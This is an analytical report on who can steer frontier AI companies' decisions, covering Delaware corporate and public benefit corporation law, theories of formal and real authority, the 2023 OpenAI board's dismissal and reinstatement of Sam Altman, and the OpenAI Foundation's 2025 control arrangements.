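# Boards, employees and investors as levers over frontier AI decisions

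## Who has a say in a frontier AI company's decisions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Much of what happens with the technology depends on ordinary company decisions, and company law determines who may make them. Directors, employees and investors each have some means of changing these decisions, which this report calls levers.

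Five decisions matter most here: whether to train a larger model, whether to release or withhold a finished model, whether to accept a military contract, whether to change the safety policy (the company's own rules on testing and safeguards), and whether to replace the chief executive. The release decision involves the most direct trade-off between revenue and safety testing. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market early, but that the longer its researchers test a trained model, the surer they can be that launching it is safe.

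### What each party may legally do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. A majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum can therefore settle any of the five questions. They can forbid a training run or turn down a contract, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, counts hiring and firing executives among a board's normal business. Courts seldom interfere, because under the business judgment rule a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

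A chief executive has only the powers that the bylaws or the board grant, though these are usually broad. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt the release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board. Under Delaware's default rule, the board would still have the right to decide, but in practice management will decide unless the board asks to.

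Employees have no vote on a company's decisions simply because they work there, though they can object or resign. Those who own shares also have whatever votes the charter attaches to them, which may be few. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock for staff that carries votes on only a limited set of matters.

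An outside investor may own a large part of a company and still have no right to run it, because only the board has the authority to manage, as a corporate law text on Open Casebook explains. Shareholders can vote on directors and some major transactions. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. But if the charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, and a company can use this rule to deny ordinary investors that power over part of its board.

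Investors may also struggle to act quickly. In Delaware, only the board or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting of shareholders, according to the legal text *Shareholder Voting*. Shareholders can act by written consent without a meeting, but only if they gather enough votes. A minority investor who dislikes a release planned for next week has no vote on it, and must rely on persuasion or on rights it negotiated when it invested.

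Shareholders' votes don't have to be proportional to their economic stakes either. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2012) section gives each share one vote unless the charter provides for more or less. Anthropic has an extreme example of a supervoting share, which is a share whose voting power exceeds its economic stake. This single share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders organised, has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. SpaceX's recent listing also left its leader, Elon Musk, in sole control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

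### Whose interests directors must serve

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in the interests of someone who has entrusted you with their property or affairs. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, presents these duties as the guide for directors, who control capital that shareholders provide. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing. For example, a director of an AI company who also owned a data-centre business could not push the company into an overpriced lease with that business. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, although Delaware courts intervene only when directors have been grossly negligent.

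In a conventional company, these duties let directors consider staff, customers or the public only so far as that advances shareholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) sets out. Directors can still justify delaying a risky model by arguing that a disaster would ruin the shareholders too, and under the business judgment rule a court will probably not second-guess them. Caution is harder to justify when it is good for the world but plainly bad for the shareholders, for example because a less careful rival will take the customers. Frontier developers have used two legal devices to give their directors more discretion in that situation.

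A nonprofit can control a for-profit company by choosing its directors. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, directors it chooses do not depend on investors for their seats. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that heads OpenAI, has held 26% of the commercial company since October 2025, but it appoints and removes all of that company's directors. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, and TIME reports that they could dismiss Altman in November 2023 only because of this.

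The other device is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter protects directors by treating their duties as satisfied if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

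The statute is much weaker as a means of forcing a company to pursue its purpose. Israel described PBC status to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, at which 2% would be worth about $30 billion. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the holding needed to sue fell to $2 million. A suit would still be hard to win, because the statute gives directors so much latitude.

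A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes the case. A private company needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. The financing would raise the investors' holding from about 25% to nearly 85% once their debt converted into shares. Other shareholders sued, alleging among other things that the committee of directors who negotiated the deal had not properly checked the market. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that PBC directors must instead balance their three sets of interests, and dismissed the claims. The ruling therefore protected directors who had let investors take control.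 A board that refused investors' money for the sake of its mission could presumably invoke the same protection, but nobody has yet tested that in court.

A company can also give up its PBC status. Delaware once required a supermajority of shareholders to approve entering or leaving the form, but it dropped that requirement in 2020, as Cooley notes. Unless the company's charter sets a higher bar, its public benefit purpose lasts only as long as the holders of most of the votes want to keep it.

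### Formal and real authority

All of this concerns formal authority, the legal right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which includes company boards among its examples. Shareholders have limited control over the board, the top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

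Their explanation is information. In their model a principal, who holds formal authority, deals with an agent, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. Take the principal to be a board and the agent to be its management. The board comes to understand the options with probability *E*, and management with probability *e*. A board that understands them picks its favourite project, which is worth *B* to it. If only management understands them, the board approves management's favourite, which is worth *αB* to the board on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far management's choice also suits the board. The board can therefore expect

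*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*, less the cost of informing itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that the board has the legal right to make every decision but understands only 20% of them, while management understands 90%. The board then settles 20% of decisions, and management settles 72% (90% of the remaining 80%). In the other 8%, neither side knows enough to decide, and nothing happens.

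Approving the proposal is rational for a board in this position, because it would probably do worse by choosing blind. Delaware law also makes approval fairly safe, since directors are fully protected when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although according to the state's own guide, they should read those reports critically. Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority further down: a principal with too much to oversee, an urgent decision, and a rule that several superiors must agree before any can intervene. Trust has the same effect, because in their model a board gains less from checking, and so checks less, the more closely its interests match those of a capable management.

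Three further results bear on AI companies.

- An uninformed board is not always helpless. If one of the options would actually harm it, and management can supply evidence that the board is able to verify, the board can refuse to approve anything until management has ruled the harmful option out. A rule that no model ships without passing certain tests works in this way. But the board must be able to check the evidence, and a board without technical staff of its own may have to take a safety report on trust.
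- Management may prefer to keep the board in the dark. A subordinate who expects an informed superior to choose something he dislikes does better by saying less, so a board is likely to hear least when the two sides disagree most.
- Stopping a project late costs more than refusing it early. If management may start without approval and the board can only reverse it afterwards, at a cost, the board will step in only when the harm exceeds that cost. For a training run that has already consumed months of computing, the harm would have to be large.

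Aghion and Tirole supported their predictions mostly with casual observation and thought conclusive evidence would need more thorough studies. Their model can guide what to look for in a company, but it cannot measure how much real authority any particular board has.

### Exit and voice

The basic model leaves out resignation. The agent has no reason to quit, because the principal's choices never leave him worse off than doing nothing would. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that quitting becomes important once the principal's preferred project can impose a substantial loss on the agent. An engineer who believes her employer's next AI model is dangerous, or who objects to working for an army, is in roughly that position.

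*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the usual starting point for this case. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and gives them more reason to speak up. Shareholders use exit when they sell their shares and voice when they vote against a director. Employees can likewise resign or sign an open letter.

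Voice and exit also affect each other. Management can ignore a complaint more easily if the person complaining has nowhere else to go. An exit threat, meaning a threat to withdraw labour, money or computing power unless a decision changes, combines the two and needs no formal authority. OpenAI's staff and investors had no legal power to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but under their pressure he was back within five days. Actual departures can weaken voice, because the employees who object most strongly are likely to be among the first to go, leaving fewer people inside to object.

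### Four questions to ask of any lever

Taken together, the law and the two theories suggest four tests for any claim that some person or group can steer a frontier developer:

1. Does its holder know about the decision in time?
2. Can the holder act, by legal right or otherwise?
3. What does acting cost the holder?
4. Can the company replace what the holder withdraws?

A lever can pass some of these tests and fail others. A director has ample power to act but may not learn of a release until its date is fixed. An engineer may know months earlier but have no vote. If she resigns, she gives up her salary and perhaps shares, and the company can probably hire someone else. It could hardly replace most of its research staff in a week, however. An investor that has already handed over its money has little left to withhold until the company needs more. A supplier of computing power can threaten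 to withhold it, but risks losing a large customer.

The holder of a lever may want more caution or more speed. Employees could threaten to resign to stop a reckless release, or to punish a board for delaying a profitable one. OpenAI's employees held valuable equity when they pressed for Altman's return, as TIME points out, so they would have lost money if the company's value had fallen. Some legal powers work in only one direction. A board can halt a release that management wants or order one that management opposes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, but its power to impose safety measures would not let it order one.

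## Why the OpenAI board's decision did not hold

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, as they had the legal right to do, and the board took him back five days later. By then, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors brought him back and resigned, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. That threat was the immediate cause of the reversal, but it doesn't explain why so many employees joined it or why the directors took it seriously.

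### What moved the staff and the board

Microsoft reduced what OpenAI's employees stood to lose by leaving. By Saturday evening, a day after the dismissal, its lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary to house Altman's team, and on Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was prepared to hire them. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to take on the staff and match their pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million per employee. Employees presumably did not know the figure. Some doubted Microsoft's verbal promise to match their pay, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report.

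The directors still took the offer seriously. Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

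Some staff were ready to leave before Microsoft announced anything. By Friday night, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, its head of research and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Researchers also had other places to go, such as Salesforce, which publicly promised to match the pay of any who resigned (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's offer let all the staff move together and keep the same leader.

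A pending tender offer gave staff a reason to want the decision reversed. In a tender offer, investors or the company buy shares from employees and other holders in one organised sale. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, and perhaps more, at an $86 billion valuation, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If only current employees had sold, and in equal amounts, $1 billion would have given each about $1.3 million. But holdings were very unequal, and analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees held $10 million or more each.

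*OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board acted. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Fortune (2023) noted that the investors had not yet wired the money and judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. It was back on track as soon as he returned. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to want Altman back, but these reports don't show how many acted on it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and then backed his return, but he testified that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend.

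Loyalty to Altman clearly motivated some employees. Hundreds joined an online campaign for his return, many posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But the first person to sign the staff letter was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who did not think highly of his management. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints she wrote in 2022, including that constant panic "generates chaos and churn". She testified that she wanted Altman back because she feared the company "completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever gave much the same reason and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Even employees who thought little of Altman had good reason to sign if they expected their colleagues to leave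 without him.

The board did very little to change anyone's mind. It had announced only that Altman was not "consistently candid", and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* traces the conflicting explanations that followed. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology benefited all of humanity, which some took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. The chief operating officer then ruled out safety and financial malfeasance and blamed a "breakdown in communication". Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive on the Sunday, also denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The staff who signed the letter complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations, PYMNTS reported. At one meeting, the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign,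 or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

At the directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned. When asked about this later, he said that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as a source and shown how little some of the charges had been checked. That may be why the directors kept quiet, but this is a guess.

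The board also had no successor willing to defend the decision. It told Murati the night before the announcement that she would be interim chief executive. She did not want the post unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, Toner testified, and never told her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Field reports that Toner thought Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Shear then replaced Murati, becoming OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, and one of his main promises was to investigate how the board had handled the dismissal.

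The threat of investor lawsuits probably mattered least. On the Monday, some investors were taking legal advice on action against the board, but it was unclear whether they would sue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023). Someone at a venture fund told The Irish Times that action could come "as soon as tomorrow", without saying what kind (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The investors' case looked weak because OpenAI's directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. But the directors did come under personal pressure. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman.

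A threat to withhold money or computing power would have been much more serious. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, noted that Microsoft had reportedly handed over only a fraction of the $13 billion it had committed, and that OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. By Kahn's account, Nadella could therefore have crippled the company within days, but the trial testimony points to the job offer as the pressure he actually applied.

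### A small model of the threat

A simple calculation helps to show how the job offer and the share sale worked together. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose 30% of staff will sign the letter whatever happens, out of loyalty to Altman. Every other employee compares what she expects to gain from signing with what she expects to lose. If Altman returns, she gains $2 million, of which $1.5 million comes from the share sale and $500,000 from everything else, such as keeping her team together. Her signature, one among hundreds, raises the chance of his return by only a tenth of a percentage point. Her expected gain from signing is therefore 0.001 × $2 million, or $2,000.

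Signing might also cost her the job. The chance of that is 10% if she signs alone, and it falls as others join, because the board cannot dismiss everyone. Losing the job costs her $25,000 if Microsoft will take her on similar terms and $250,000 if she has to find work for herself. If a share *s* of her colleagues sign, she signs too when

0.001 × gain from Altman's return > 0.10 × (1 − *s*) × loss from leaving.

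With both the job offer and the share sale in place, the right-hand side is $2,500 × (1 − *s*), which drops below $2,000 once more than 20% have signed. The loyal 30% have already signed, so everyone else does too. Without the job offer, an employee would wait until 92% had signed. Without the share sale, her expected gain would be only $500, and she would wait until 80% had signed.

The directors value an intact OpenAI under a chief executive they trust at 100, and OpenAI with Altman reinstated at 60. Losing a share *x* of the staff reduces the first value to 100 × (1 − *x*), so the directors give in if they expect more than 40% to leave. Only some of the employees who sign would actually leave, say 70% if Microsoft were hiring and 30% if it were not.

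| Conditions | Share who must sign before the undecided join | Share who sign | Share who would leave | Value of holding out | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer and share sale | 20% | 100% | 70% | 30 | Reinstate Altman |
| Share sale only | 92% | 30% | 9% | 91 | Hold out |
| Job offer only | 80% | 30% | 21% | 79 | Hold out |
| Neither | 98% | 30% | 9% | 91 | Hold out |

With these numbers, the board wins if either the share sale or the job offer is missing, but the job offer matters more. If 85% of staff were loyal enough to sign regardless, the rest would still join them without the share sale, 70% would leave, and the board would give in. Without the job offer, only about a quarter of the staff would leave, and the board could hold out. The offer makes people more willing to sign and more likely to mean it, which is close to what Toner told the court.

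The share sale was decisive only if staff had little else to gain from Altman's return. An undecided employee who valued his return at more than $1.75 million for other reasons would have signed the letter without the sale.

The most doubtful number is the $250,000 loss assumed if Microsoft had not been involved. A leading researcher with an offer from Salesforce would have lost far less, and if her loss were $28,000 or less, she would have signed even without Microsoft's involvement. The larger figure is more realistic for someone in a support role or an employee whose visa depended on her job.

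Early signatures matter much more than late ones. If the loyal group were 15% of staff instead of 30%, nobody else would sign, even with both the job offer and the share sale in place. This is why Murati's conduct mattered so much. Once 90% have signed, the expected cost of joining them is only $250, and people with little at stake will add their names. An employee may also fear what colleagues will think if she refuses. Business Insider reported, according to Wccftech, that some staff felt pressure to sign. The signature count is therefore good evidence that the threat had become overwhelming, but not of how strongly each signatory felt.

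How much the board valued Altman's return mattered just as much. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. A director who believed that would not reinstate Altman merely to save the company. But under Microsoft's plan, the staff would stay together and resume the same work inside a large for-profit company, with no nonprofit above them. Even a director willing to lose OpenAI might think that worse than having Altman back.

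### Did the staff hold the power?

The argument that the staff forced the reversal is that OpenAI could not replace them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Nadella then asked the board for its reasons but did not get them. He denies having demanded Altman's reinstatement, but Tasha McCauley, a director, recalled that he "wanted to restore things as they had been" and that the board disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. The board could evidently refuse OpenAI's largest investor as long as the company still had a workforce. Nadella also presents his job offer as a response to the revolt, having testified that employees were planning to leave en masse and that he did not want recruiters to pick them off.

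OpenAI's staff never carried out their threat to leave, so nobody knows how many would have gone. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former employees told Business Insider they disliked the idea of working at Microsoft, which they considered bureaucratic. According to Wccftech, one former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff. The threat to leave OpenAI may still have been real, since people who disliked Microsoft could have gone elsewhere. Murati was worried enough to ask Nadella for a public show of support, so that researchers would not leave for "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI.

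The board may also have suspected that the staff's threat to quit was a bluff. Murati texted Altman early on Monday that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and The Irish Times reported after the letter appeared that they were prepared to test the threat, but they never did. The staff had also demanded that every director resign, but Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat.

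### Did Microsoft hold it?

On this view, Microsoft exerted its power through the staff, because it supplied the money, the computing power and somewhere else to work. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled in court that Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she found the remark "terrifying".

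The best evidence for Microsoft's power is that it helped draw up the list of candidates for the new board. On the Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella and his colleagues the names of possible directors. Nadella rejected one, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answered another with "Strong strong no". They also proposed candidates. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the OpenAI Foundation, testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones, so they may still have made the final decision.

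Microsoft did not always get its way. Its president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let the economist Larry Summers help decide Altman's future, but Summers joined the board anyway. Hiring OpenAI's staff was not Nadella's preferred result either. He called it a choice "in a world of bad choices", made because he feared losing them to competitors. Microsoft had billions of dollars invested in OpenAI and customers who relied on OpenAI's models, so cutting off OpenAI's computing would have hurt Microsoft too. GeekWire notes that the documents are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims against both companies.

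### Did Altman hold it through both?

Altman was the only person who dealt with every side. Early in the weekend he told investors he would return only with a new board and governance structure, as Fortune (2023) reported. He and Nadella rejected a compromise that D'Angelo was trying to arrange. He also asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, so he knew about the staff's threat before the directors received it and had some say in when it was sent. On Tuesday he proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the three directors who took over.

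The pressure on the board from staff and from Microsoft depended on Sam Altman. Staff would stay if he came back, and Microsoft had promised to support him "in whatever way is needed". Neither had an obvious alternative leader, so the directors could satisfy both by satisfying him.

This is the most convincing of the three accounts, but it is easy to overstate because Altman did not control events. On Sunday night he offered to walk away if that would help, and on Tuesday he accepted an investigation into his own conduct and a board that he did not sit on. "It's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote to Microsoft's executives. He needed both Microsoft and the staff. With Microsoft alone, he would have been just another founder with a rich backer, and if he had only had the staff, he would have been asking hundreds of people to quit with nowhere to go together. His advantage was that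 he could use both threats at once and offer to end them.

### What a better-prepared board could have done

The directors could have checked their evidence by having an outside lawyer interview the people named in the memo, and explained it by publishing a summary on the day they acted. They had the time, since Sutskever testified that he spent about a year gathering material, yet he called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. In the model, a convincing explanation shrinks the group that signs out of loyalty, and reducing that group from 30% to 15% stops the revolt before it spreads.

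On the Monday of the crisis, Platformer judged that Altman was so popular that the board could not have beaten him even if it had communicated well. But the public did not yet know that the case against Altman had come largely from his own chief scientist and chief technology officer. Staff might have reacted differently if both had told them so in person.

For the decision to hold, the board needed a successor who agreed with it. The directors could have asked Murati weeks earlier whether she did, and found someone else if she hesitated, but each extra person they consulted might have warned Altman. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing him. The majority was also fragile because it needed the vote of Sutskever, who had at one point favoured removing Toner from the board.

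Telling Microsoft at least a few hours before the announcement carried the same risk, but it was probably worth taking. Nadella testified that his first concern was continuity for Microsoft's customers and that the board's brief statement "just didn't sort of suffice". A proper explanation and a promise that the service would continue might not have won him over, but they might have delayed Microsoft's job offer. A delay of a few days would have given the board a chance to calm the staff.

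Waiting until the share sale closed in December would have given employees less reason to demand Altman's return, because they would already have had their cash. But that cash would also have made it easier for them to afford to quit. The buyers would have had a much stronger grievance than they actually did, because they would have paid a price based on an $86 billion valuation while the directors were privately preparing to dismiss the chief executive.

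The board's remaining option was to let people leave. It looked for other ways to keep OpenAI running, and discussed a merger that would have put its rival Anthropic in charge. Holding out for another week might have worked if most of the signatories were bluffing, but otherwise OpenAI's research staff would have moved to Microsoft, and no later apology would have brought them back. Giving in was defensible given what the directors knew by Tuesday, and their worst mistakes came before the announcement.

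OpenAI's board chose a bad moment to dismiss its chief executive, gave almost no reasons and appointed a successor who wanted him back. A more experienced board would probably have avoided at least some of these mistakes, so the episode alone does not show that boards are weak. But even that board would have depended on Microsoft for computing power and on employees whose wealth rose and fell with the company's valuation, and better preparation could not have changed either dependence within a few weeks.

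The board also lacked information long before November. Toner and McCauley learned that ChatGPT had launched from screenshots on social media. They relied on Murati and Sutskever to judge Altman, and when both changed sides, the board lost its main witnesses and its chosen successor to Altman. Aghion and Tirole describe this gap between formal and real authority. A board could narrow it if it had its own staff and a right to advance notice of releases.

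Dismissing a popular chief executive is also an unusually hard test of a board's power. At OpenAI, it gave the staff a leader to rally around and a single demand that the board could grant overnight. Delaying a model for more safety testing would give them neither, so a board that cannot remove its chief executive might still be able to stop a release.

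## How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company since 2025

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit control that had made his dismissal possible. The commercial arm would have become a public benefit corporation that ran its own business. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

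OpenAI completed a quite different restructuring on October 28, 2025. Its commercial arm did become a PBC, called OpenAI Group, but the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, chooses OpenAI Group's directors. The table summarizes Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | Before (2019–2025) | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors; can veto safety decisions |
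| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | At best, directors balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

### Who changed OpenAI's mind

Two state attorneys general could challenge the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings began her review in October 2024, when news of a conversion first emerged, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit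 in charge after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes these talks more mildly, as nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with both offices.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics made up of legal advocates and former OpenAI employees, tried to influence the same two officials with an open letter in April 2025. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. A week later, Not For Private Gain objected that the revised plan was still too weak, because a PBC's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the company wrote one into its certificate of incorporation. In October, OpenAI added such a duty to the certificate, but only for safety and security.

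OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a hostile bid from Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly for that purpose. Such rights would also stop ordinary investors from acquiring control.

The attorneys general probably mattered most, since OpenAI needed them not to object. The critics' open letter arrived only weeks before the reversal and months into the review, so its timing is weak evidence that it changed the outcome. Their argument about directors' duties reappeared in the final terms, but Jennings says the primacy of the mission was one of her aims from the start. All of these accounts come from people with an interest in taking credit.

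### What the memorandum gives the Foundation

Bonta set out his conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Jennings issued a closely matching statement. The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors. Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation would still control the company's board if it sold its entire 26% stake.

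The Foundation can also remove directors, but the company's certificate lets shareholders do so too, by a two-thirds vote and for up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. They could not reach that without Microsoft, which held roughly 27% when the restructuring closed. Shareholders could remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

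Several vetoes protect these rights. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, or weaken the Class N shares specifically. It also needs approval to create most new kinds of stock that carry votes on directors. The Foundation's board may still choose to give up the Class N shares.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond a PBC's usual balancing duty, so a director who votes to delay a dangerous model need not argue that the delay will eventually be profitable. The company's directors have this freedom only on safety and security, whereas the nonprofit's directors had it over every decision in 2023.

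The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. Releasing a powerful model surely counts, but a military contract or a lobbying campaign may not. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, and it later asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

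The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know which decisions need its approval. This gap is important because an approval right obliges the company to bring a decision to the committee, whereas a committee with only a right to halt has to notice a problem in time.

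Two other clauses could help the Foundation get information, which the 2023 board badly lacked. The SSC's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also lend the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could use this clause to get its own engineers for checking the company's safety reports.

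The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a material reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights. Moving the Foundation's or the company's headquarters out of California requires the same notice. The attorney general cannot veto these steps, but he can use the notice period to examine them, with experts at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court.

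### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing in October 2025. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that, if all of that money bought newly issued shares, the Foundation's stake shrank to about 22.3% while its value rose to roughly $190 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will entitle it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says these holdings link the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly.

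Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The other two attend the company's board as non-voting observers. They are Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. OpenAI says it arranged the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance".

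The overlap has a practical advantage, because directors who regularly see the company's papers will know more about it than a separate board would. But it greatly weakens the power to remove directors. If the company's board behaved badly, nine of the eleven people who could replace it would be judging themselves, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not outvote them.

The memorandum required that, within a year, one director in addition to the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. It referred to a "current" director, and OpenAI's page described an existing director moving off the company's board. OpenAI instead brought in Christiano, so nobody had to leave the company's board. A newcomer may well be more independent than a director who has just helped run the company, but the number of directors on both boards stayed at nine.

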